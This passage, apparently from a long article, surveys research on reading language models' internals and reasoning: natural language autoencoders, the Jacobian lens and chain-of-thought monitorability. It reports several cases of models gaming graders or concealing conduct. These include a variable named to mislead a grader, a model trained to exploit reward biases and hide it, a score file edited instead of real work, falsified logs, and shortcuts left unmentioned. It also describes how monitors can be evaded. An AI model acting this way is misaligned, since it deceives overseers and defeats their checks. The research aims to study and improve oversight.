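Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether changing an explanation could predictably change what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. They estimate that the edit worked about half the time.

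The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers ran a second test that didn't name the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the instructions above the request rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. This behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

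Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the edited state affects the model's choice, but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards. It could instead be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and either would respond to the edit in the same way.

### What auditors learned from the explanations

Anthropic used the method to audit its models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

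For a more controlled test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included made-up research on 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Another language model acted as auditor and succeeded if it traced the odd behaviours to the Haiku model's knowledge of reward models.

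According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who hadn't seen the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the explanations and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not for their common cause. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have partly recalled the made-up research instead of reading it from the activations.

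The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They generated explanations of the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any explanation referred to a test. The model counted as aware in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16 percent in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but below 1 percent in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

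Counting any one of 50 explanations makes the rate sensitive to rare mistakes. If each explanation had a 0.1 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others, the share of transcripts with at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rarer than this. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or altered the model's internal representation of being in a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would change in the same way if that internal state represented only that a prompt looks artificial. The evidence therefore shows that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence that the model believes it is in a test.

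Sampling can also miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's writing than in the explanations, because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage that mentioned it. Covering a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens, since the method generates about 500 tokens for every activation.

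*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows that explanations can also reveal things a model seems to know but doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from explanations of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. Native languages, like graders and tests, are familiar concepts, so these results show that the method can reveal what a model omits, but not that it can convey concepts the overseer lacks.

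### A discharge described as an angry god

Suppose the priest attaches a natural language autoencoder to the machine that forecasts storms. The verbalizer writes "the god is very angry" whenever the machine represents a strong charge. If the reconstructor has learned that these words go with a strong charge, it can rebuild the activation perfectly. The explanation will then score very well even though it is false.

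Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ a rule that replaces every text with a different one, never using the same replacement twice. If a new verbalizer applies σ to what it writes, and a new reconstructor reverses σ before it reads, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

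Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, even if every explanation is now false. The proof shows that such a pair can exist, but not that training would produce one.

Zhang and Turner came surprisingly close to producing one. They asked Claude for false statements about each text instead of its best guesses, and used those statements as the starting point for training an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, but only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal version. False statements can still vary with the text, so a reconstructor may learn which falsehood goes with which activation. However, Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word correctly, which could explain much of the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims from a released Qwen autoencoder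 by flipping them one at a time, and also found cases where the reconstruction depended on wording whose content was false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use several safeguards against private codes. They first train the verbalizer on Claude's readable guesses, then penalize it for moving too far from that style. In some early runs without this first step, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. They also paraphrased finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this check would miss a code like the angry god, because the reconstructor could decode "the deity is furious" as a strong charge in either language.

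Editing the explanation might not expose it either. If the priest changed "very angry" to "calm", the reconstructor could produce the activation for a weak charge, and the machine would stop forecasting lightning, as he expected. He needs a test where anger and charge lead to different predictions. For instance, he could ask the machine what happens when a pious man and a thief each touch the charged jar. If the god's anger caused the shock, the jar might spare the pious man, but the machine would forecast the same shock for both.

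Šekrst and Geld propose a similar safeguard. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims about a state: that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor can identify the state well enough from these words even if the claim about its purpose is false. They would therefore treat claims about purpose as hypotheses until someone has changed the state and checked the predicted effect. They warn that researchers often have no independent way to learn the truth about deception and hidden goals in real models.

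Training removes phrases that carry no information. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses, and the sentence disappeared from the explanations after fewer than 100 of about 780 training steps. "The god is very angry" would be more likely to survive, because it carries information about the charge that the reconstructor can use.

Real autoencoders have an advantage over the priest's, because Claude already has the concept of charge and can supply the word from the start. The risk of a wrong name is greatest for distinctions that are missing from both Claude and the human writing it learned from.

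Denamganaï looked for private meanings by having a reconstructor from one family of models read explanations written for another. The outside reconstructor helped a monitor as much as the original did for Qwen, but somewhat less for Gemma. Private meanings were therefore not the main reason the explanations were hard to use.

More seriously, the explanations did little to help a monitor tell true accounts from false ones. In Denamganaï's test, a monitor chose between a true summary of a conversation and eight false versions that changed one or two details. Denamganaï took the monitor's score with irrelevant evidence as a baseline and measured how much of the gap between that and a perfect score the evidence closed. When a language model acted as the monitor, the explanations closed 12 percent of the gap for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The conversations themselves closed between 92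 and 100 percent for the same monitor.

### Invented details

A verbalizer can also add details that its source text doesn't contain. In one example from Anthropic, an explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, Zhang and Turner report that 64 percent of claims about themes were plausible, compared with only 28 percent of claims about names and other entities and 24 percent of claims about details.

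Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that read only the explanations picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. In one case, the source gave a performer's stage name and real name. The explanation indicated that someone's real name was coming, but gave three different wrong names.

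Some claims that the text doesn't support may still describe the model's internal state correctly. A model processing a passage about Korean history might represent a chronicle that the passage never mentions. But three incompatible names for one person are more likely to be made up.

Findings differ on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In reruns with three open models, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21 to 7.6 percent. Both later studies used models other than Claude, which may explain the difference.

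Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes over details and to give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones for 50 extra training steps. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Their judge could reward only claims it could check against the text. When describing hidden reasoning, a verbalizer trained this way could still behave like the vault's human simulator and report what the judge would believe.

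### What the explanations leave out

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unrecovered. Some of this loss is probably due to the method rather than to English. The FVE was still rising with training, the explanations were short, and the reconstructor may have missed information that a better reader could use. A lower FVE also doesn't always mean a less useful explanation. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE than the two Haiku ones but did best on four of five tests of what readers could learn from the text.

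The explanations omit some information that is easy to put into English. Denamganaï put misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether each hint had caused the model's answer by removing it. A simple probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also found little improvement on a similar task and suggest that activations may contain little such information. Denamganaï's probe results show that this can't be the whole reason, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

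The reward itself can discourage useful partial answers. Lek and colleagues show that, for activations of length 1, the smallest expected squared error is

2 − 2|μ|,

where μ is the average of the activations that an explanation leaves possible. Suppose, in a world with only four states, positive charge points right, negative charge left, wet ground up and dry ground down, all equally likely. With no explanation, the average is zero and the error is 2. "There is charge" rules out the two kinds of ground, but the remaining directions cancel out and the error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing from telling the priest that the jar is charged unless it can also say which kind of charge it has. Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so partial information can help. In their tests it kept much of the gain in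 usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

More training can make explanations lose information that overseers want. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations got better at naming plausible methods for mathematics problems early in training, then got worse, while reconstruction kept improving. Their baseline also used activations from only one layer, and for some models that were hiding a secret word, it revealed the word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer.

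Unnamed concepts could make up another, possibly small, part of the remainder. Suppose a concept is active in one activation out of 1,000 and moves that activation as far from the mean as activations typically are. Explanations that always left it out would lower the FVE by only about 0.001. Even with a score of 0.99, explanations could therefore omit a rare and dangerous concept. A perfect score wouldn't show that the overseer could understand the explanations either, because a verbalizer with enough room might simply copy the input text without translating its concepts into terms the overseer knows.

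Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that a model can't express it in language. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to report the trigger even though other tools can detect it. The trigger wouldn't necessarily be an alien concept, since people might describe it easily once they had found it. Related work on the J-space, the activity that can influence a model's words, also separates what a model can report from what it can't.

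Subtracting one model's activations from another's can make small signals easier to see. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of original models from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. They then put the differences into words and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

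Researchers could subtract each rebuilt activation from the original and examine the remainder with the tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose for structures without names. Random noise wouldn't recur from one text to the next, and people could describe an ordinary missing detail once they had found it.

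## The Jacobian lens: which internal states can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder tries to describe a whole activation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked the narrower question of which internal states a model could put into words and what the model uses them for. They found that these states account for a small part of Claude's activity but carry most of the multi-step reasoning the team tested. This is encouraging for an overseer, although the method could hardly have found a concept that has no word.

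### From a nudge to a word

For each token in a model's vocabulary, the *Jacobian lens* finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a very small change to an activation would raise or lower token scores after passing through the remaining layers. They repeat the calculation on 1,000 short texts and average the results.

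Averaging matters because a nudge can have an effect in one text that it doesn't have in others. Suppose one nudge raises the score of "thunder" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three texts. The average is 0.2, so the lens connects the direction of that nudge with thunder. Another nudge raises the score by 0.6 in the first text and lowers it by 0.3 in each of the others. Its average is zero, so the lens doesn't connect its direction with thunder.

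In symbols, let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The lens for layer ℓ is the matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Each entry gives the change in one final number per unit of change in one earlier number. Mathematicians call such a table of slopes a Jacobian. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

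scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h),

where norm rescales the numbers and W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that anyone can read.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

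### Why the J-space isn't a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that can be rebuilt by combining positive amounts of up to about 25 of these word patterns. An activation's J-space component is the closest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

Despite its name, the J-space is a set of cones rather than an ordinary subspace, such as a flat plane inside a room. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out that it is "not even a linear subspace" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited from neuroscientists and AI researchers. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members, but the J-space may not. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, three words had the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1),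 and a description could use only one word. The J-space would then be three rays starting from zero. The points (2, 0) and (0, 1) each lie on a ray, but their sum, (2, 1), does not. With 25 patterns allowed, the rays become cones, one for every possible choice of 25 words.

The mistake matters because it wrongly suggests that a network stores thoughts that have words separately from thoughts that don't. A model has more word patterns than an activation has numbers, and together these patterns typically span the whole space. Adding and subtracting enough of them can then rebuild any activation exactly, though a list of thousands of weighted words wouldn't help a reader understand it. Being outside the J-space only means having no short description in single tokens.

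The Jacobian lens can't put most of the model's activity into words. In the middle layers, the J-space component explains at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. *J-Space* warns against reading this as 10 percent of the model's dimensions or information. A natural language autoencoder recovers far more of the variance, but some of what it recovers may play no part in reasoning.

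### Swapping a spider for an ant

A word on the list might only reflect a calculation that happens elsewhere. To find out, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens. They then measured how much of the spider pattern and how much of the ant pattern the activation contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

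h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider),

where v is a word's pattern and c the amount of it. An activation with 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would end up with 1 of spider and 5 of ant, and nothing else would change. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude could also use the same pattern to answer different kinds of questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, Claude named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words.

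These tests show that the word patterns matter, but not that they matter more than other activity about the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore located each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about it. They split each average into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. In the reporting test, Claude had to name an item it had been told to think of, such as a sport. In the reasoning test, it had to use a concept that the question only implied.

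| What the researchers swapped | Reporting: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word patterns | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance in the first test and 10 to 15 percent in the second. The last row suggests that even the remainder's modest effect came mostly from later layers turning the remainder back into word patterns.

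### What Claude can do without it

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at every token, except those for words Claude was about to say. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 still classified the mood of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

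Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" but still interacted normally. The separation is less complete than that, because removing more patterns, or removing them from later layers, also tended to make answers incoherent.

The division also appears within a single topic, such as the language of a Spanish passage. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude evidently also had the information about the language in another form, which the swap didn't change.

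Sometimes a word appears in the lens only when a task requires it. Claude keeps track of line length so that it can break the next line in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65" but not where it broke lines.

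A model can do some of this silent work in writing instead. On school mathematics problems, removing the J-space hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. A monitor may therefore find the same intermediate results in either the chain of thought or the J-space, so the lens could still reveal them if a model stops writing them down.

### What a monitor would see

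Planning an unfamiliar crime requires combining facts in a new way, and that kind of reasoning seems to depend on the J-space. If so, a monitor limited to human words could see much of what matters in current models, even when the model writes nothing suspicious. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

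The investment fund's plan never mentioned lying, but the system could still have had the concept active while writing it, and the lens might then reveal it. The lens wouldn't help in the case Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, where the system never uses the concept of a lie.

Suppose the priest could point such a lens at the physicist. He might see "charge", "jar", "priest" and "death". He wouldn't understand the first word, but the other three would give him reason to keep away from jars. But a physicist who wanted to warn him rather than harm him would have the same four words in mind. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them.

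The researchers also tested how much this hinders an auditor. An AI auditor assessed 18 claims about what Claude had been thinking in six transcripts. With the word lists, it did about as well on four of the transcripts as an auditor that had explanations from a natural language autoencoder. It did worse on more specific claims, such as whether Claude had registered that its answer met a hidden goal. On that transcript it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the other auditor scored 10. The test itself favours the autoencoder, because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used one.

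Reporting a state is also different from explaining it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the experiments, treat reportability as the main sign that information is widely available in a person's brain. But they add that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes, and they suspect that the J-space has a similar limit. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had done it. An overseer might therefore learn from the lens that Claude is considering 42 without learning where the number came from.

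Developers may be able to influence which words appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask. They never trained it on uninterrupted tasks, but its dishonesty score on one test of such tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the lens, and removing their patterns brought the score back to 0.22. This suggests that training what a model would say if asked can affect what it does when nobody asks. Such training could help keep silent reasoning close to human words, though the model already knew the words trained here.

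### Looking for words and finding them

The lens has one pattern per token, so every concept it finds has a name. In the test with the split concepts, the researchers located the concepts without the lens, which partly answers the worry that this is circular. But they chose those concepts from categories like countries and animals, whose members have names. The results show that Claude reasons about spiders mainly through the part of its activity tied to the word "spider". They can't show how it would reason with a concept nobody has a word for, which is the kind of concept the lightning analogy is about.

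The lens can miss even familiar concepts. The failed swaps with number words may mean that Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working concept of five doesn't match the token "five". The lens can also show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot", because the model's vocabulary splits these longer words into pieces.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. A *template lens* has patterns for about 12,700 whole words, each made by averaging activations from passages that lead up to the word. The researchers used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and to change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. An *oracle lens* uses a trained model to propose whole phrases. When a user had taken too much of a painkiller, it proposed phrases including "that's dangerous!" before Claude had replied. Both lenses can express more than single tokens,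 but the template lens still needs a list of words, and the oracle lens can only describe things in human phrases.

In the commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish the J-space from the set of concepts a model uses. That set might have a single concept for "dog", "Dog" and "chien", which are separate tokens. It might also have concepts for "sheepdog", for a dog that does something, and for a dog that something happens to. The J-space might overlap with only part of this set.

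Sparse autoencoders provide a check that doesn't start from words. At most about 15 percent of the directions they found closely matched a few word patterns, not counting those that produce the next word. Most of the others seemed to track routine details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. This suggests that much of the activity outside the J-space is harmless. But people could easily mistake a concept they can't recognise for noise or a dull grammatical feature.

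The same uncertainty affects the lens itself. At some tokens, its top words make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something real that they don't recognise. If Claude has alien concepts, these tokens are worth searching for them.

The lens could also miss harmful behavior that it has a word for. Claude continues Spanish text without consulting the word "Spanish", and a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might likewise run without the word "harm". This is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient.

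### Chinese words for a moment of doubt

Neel Nanda tested the method independently, with two junior researchers, on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports mixed results in the commentary. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported. The tests on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. On multi-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step before it. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose patterns are related. He accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, and expects the lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

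The lens also gave an unexpected result in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole question. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the lens showed tokens that mean "what does it mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". The same tokens tended to appear after crossword clues, puns and other ambiguous text. When the researchers pushed the activations away from them, Qwen more often missed the point, for example taking "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. The finding is preliminary, and removing the patterns instead of pushing against them had little effect.

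The concept is easy to understand once translated, but a lens limited to English tokens could have missed it. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that no single word can express. The lens's vocabulary therefore partly determines what an overseer sees, as the priests' four labels did.

Researchers can still only guess why Claude's reasoning is tied to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is efficient to keep intermediate results in a form close to them. If so, a model that also produces images might develop a visual part of its workspace, which a list of words would describe poorly. Nanda raises a similar concern about future models that reason at length in vectors instead of text. He writes that with enough training to reason this way, their internal states may drift away from the directions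 that correspond to human language.

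## Written reasoning that drifts from ordinary English

Nanda's concern about vectors is that a model may stop writing its reasoning down. A model can also keep writing but drift away from ordinary English. The monitor would then have the text but understand little of it, much like the priest with the physicist's notes. Researchers have found odd language in the reasoning of several models, though the concepts behind it have mostly turned out to be familiar.

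### Mixed languages and "watchers"

The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early case in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the right place. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported a slight loss in performance. Switching between Chinese and English requires no new concepts, and a translator can undo it. Language mixing has persisted in a mild form. In its system card for Codex 5.3, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found about 0.55 percent of the model's reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5.

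The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, is harder to translate. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo, lists "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "gloom" and "marinade" among its recurring words. In a test where the instructions forbade using code, o3 wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess that "vantage" means something like a record, but "(makes illusions)", which o3 inserted into a sentence about its final reward, is much harder to interpret.

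Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, compared versions of o3 from different stages of training, all before any safety training, to look for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about who might grade or check the model from outside the scenario it has been given. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and more of those uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario. They needed extensive manual review to notice this, because the words look ordinary. A monitor that had learned what the words meant in the early versions would have misread the later ones.

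The model also came to use "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for a whole category of things. Across five of the tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". The word usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but it also appeared when the model recalled similar tasks, which it may have invented, about subjects like mine safety.

Apollo has tried to work out what such words mean but has not produced a stable dictionary, because the meanings change with context. The words also became common faster on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on alignment tests. They are therefore unlikely to be a secret code for misconduct, since answering a chemistry question involves little that would need hiding.

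The full transcripts don't settle why o3 acted as it did, either. In a discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one comment describes the reasoning as so long, non-linear and dependent on the model's own vocabulary that it fits "many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model took an action. Of the cases so far, this is the closest to the lightning analogy. But the reason may be missing from the text, or there may be no single reason, and in either case new concepts wouldn't help the overseer.

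### Why rewarding answers could change the language

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code usually rewards the final answer, whatever the reasoning looks like. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds four times. A common method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, subtracts the average of 0.5, and makes all the words in an attempt more or less likely according to the result. If "vantage" happens to occur in three successes and one failure, the total push on it is

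3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.

If a model happens to use an unusual word in reasoning that is rewarded for a correct answer, it will use the word more often, even if the word did nothing to help. Over many problems these accidents should roughly cancel out, but some can become habits, and rewarding correct answers does not discourage harmless habits. The word may later become useful in the model's reasoning. Penalties for long reasoning also encourage abbreviations and skipped steps.

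The model's first training, on human text, pulls the other way. Developers often strengthen this pull by penalising the model for moving away from its starting version. Let π₀(c) be the probability that the starting version writes the chain of thought c, R(c) the average reward that follows c, and β the strength of the penalty. The model with the best total score writes c with probability proportional to

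π₀(c) × e^(R(c)/β).

Suppose the model starts out 1,000 times as likely to write a solution in plain English as in some private idiom. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. But if the idiom raises the average reward by 0.1 and β is 0.01, its relative likelihood grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model becomes about 22 times as likely to use the idiom as plain English. Training on human text therefore keeps reasoning readable only as long as a private idiom offers little advantage. DeepSeek's slight loss in performance suggests that keeping to one language may make reasoning less effective.

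Long problems also push a model toward clear writing. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The model has to be able to use these notes, and it learned to read from human writing. But the answer can be right even if no one else can understand the notes.

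### More reasoning without text

Most of the newer evidence concerns omission, where models write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, says in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

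According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes at most.

Other researchers found a similar jump with a broader set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. For GPT-5.5, this time was about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same project had predicted, from data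 up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

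exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training could later do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

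Solving a problem silently doesn't show that a model has new concepts. A person can do a long sum in their head using the same arithmetic they would use on paper. But Redwood's researchers point out that silent reasoning might drift further from human patterns of thought, because human text no longer constrains it. If a vocabulary gap developed in silent reasoning, the chain of thought wouldn't show it, and an overseer would have to look for it in the activations.

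### Loops inside the model

A change in design can also give a model more room for silent reasoning. A *looped transformer* passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. With 60 layers and four passes, for example, it can do up to 240 steps in sequence, compared with 60 for an ordinary model with those layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much reasoning a design allows without text, and calls for companies to disclose such information.

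The Information reported that Astra uses this design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that looping alone doesn't suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation, so the model may need fewer written steps, but a larger ordinary model would have the same advantage. The number of loops also matters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four, while the academic model Huginn was trained with up to 32. The post also discusses the worry that OpenAI has started a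 race towards more loops. A model with a few loops would still depend on writing for long tasks, but one with hundreds might work through whole plans in its activations alone.

### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that directly discouraged the model from writing certain things in its reasoning. Words about cheating on tasks became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the direct pressure on the reasoning is the likely reason it mentioned them less in the first run.

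A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported an improvement, but the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. It omitted the rest, perhaps to conceal them. Everyone involved knew what a shortcut was, so these omissions don't show a gap in concepts.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same problem in o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight appeared in 54.9 percent of samples late in this training, but in only 2.7 percent from the released model. Falsification and other bad behaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model behaved well for better reasons or had learned not to write about being watched.

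AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures what models can do when told to, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use.

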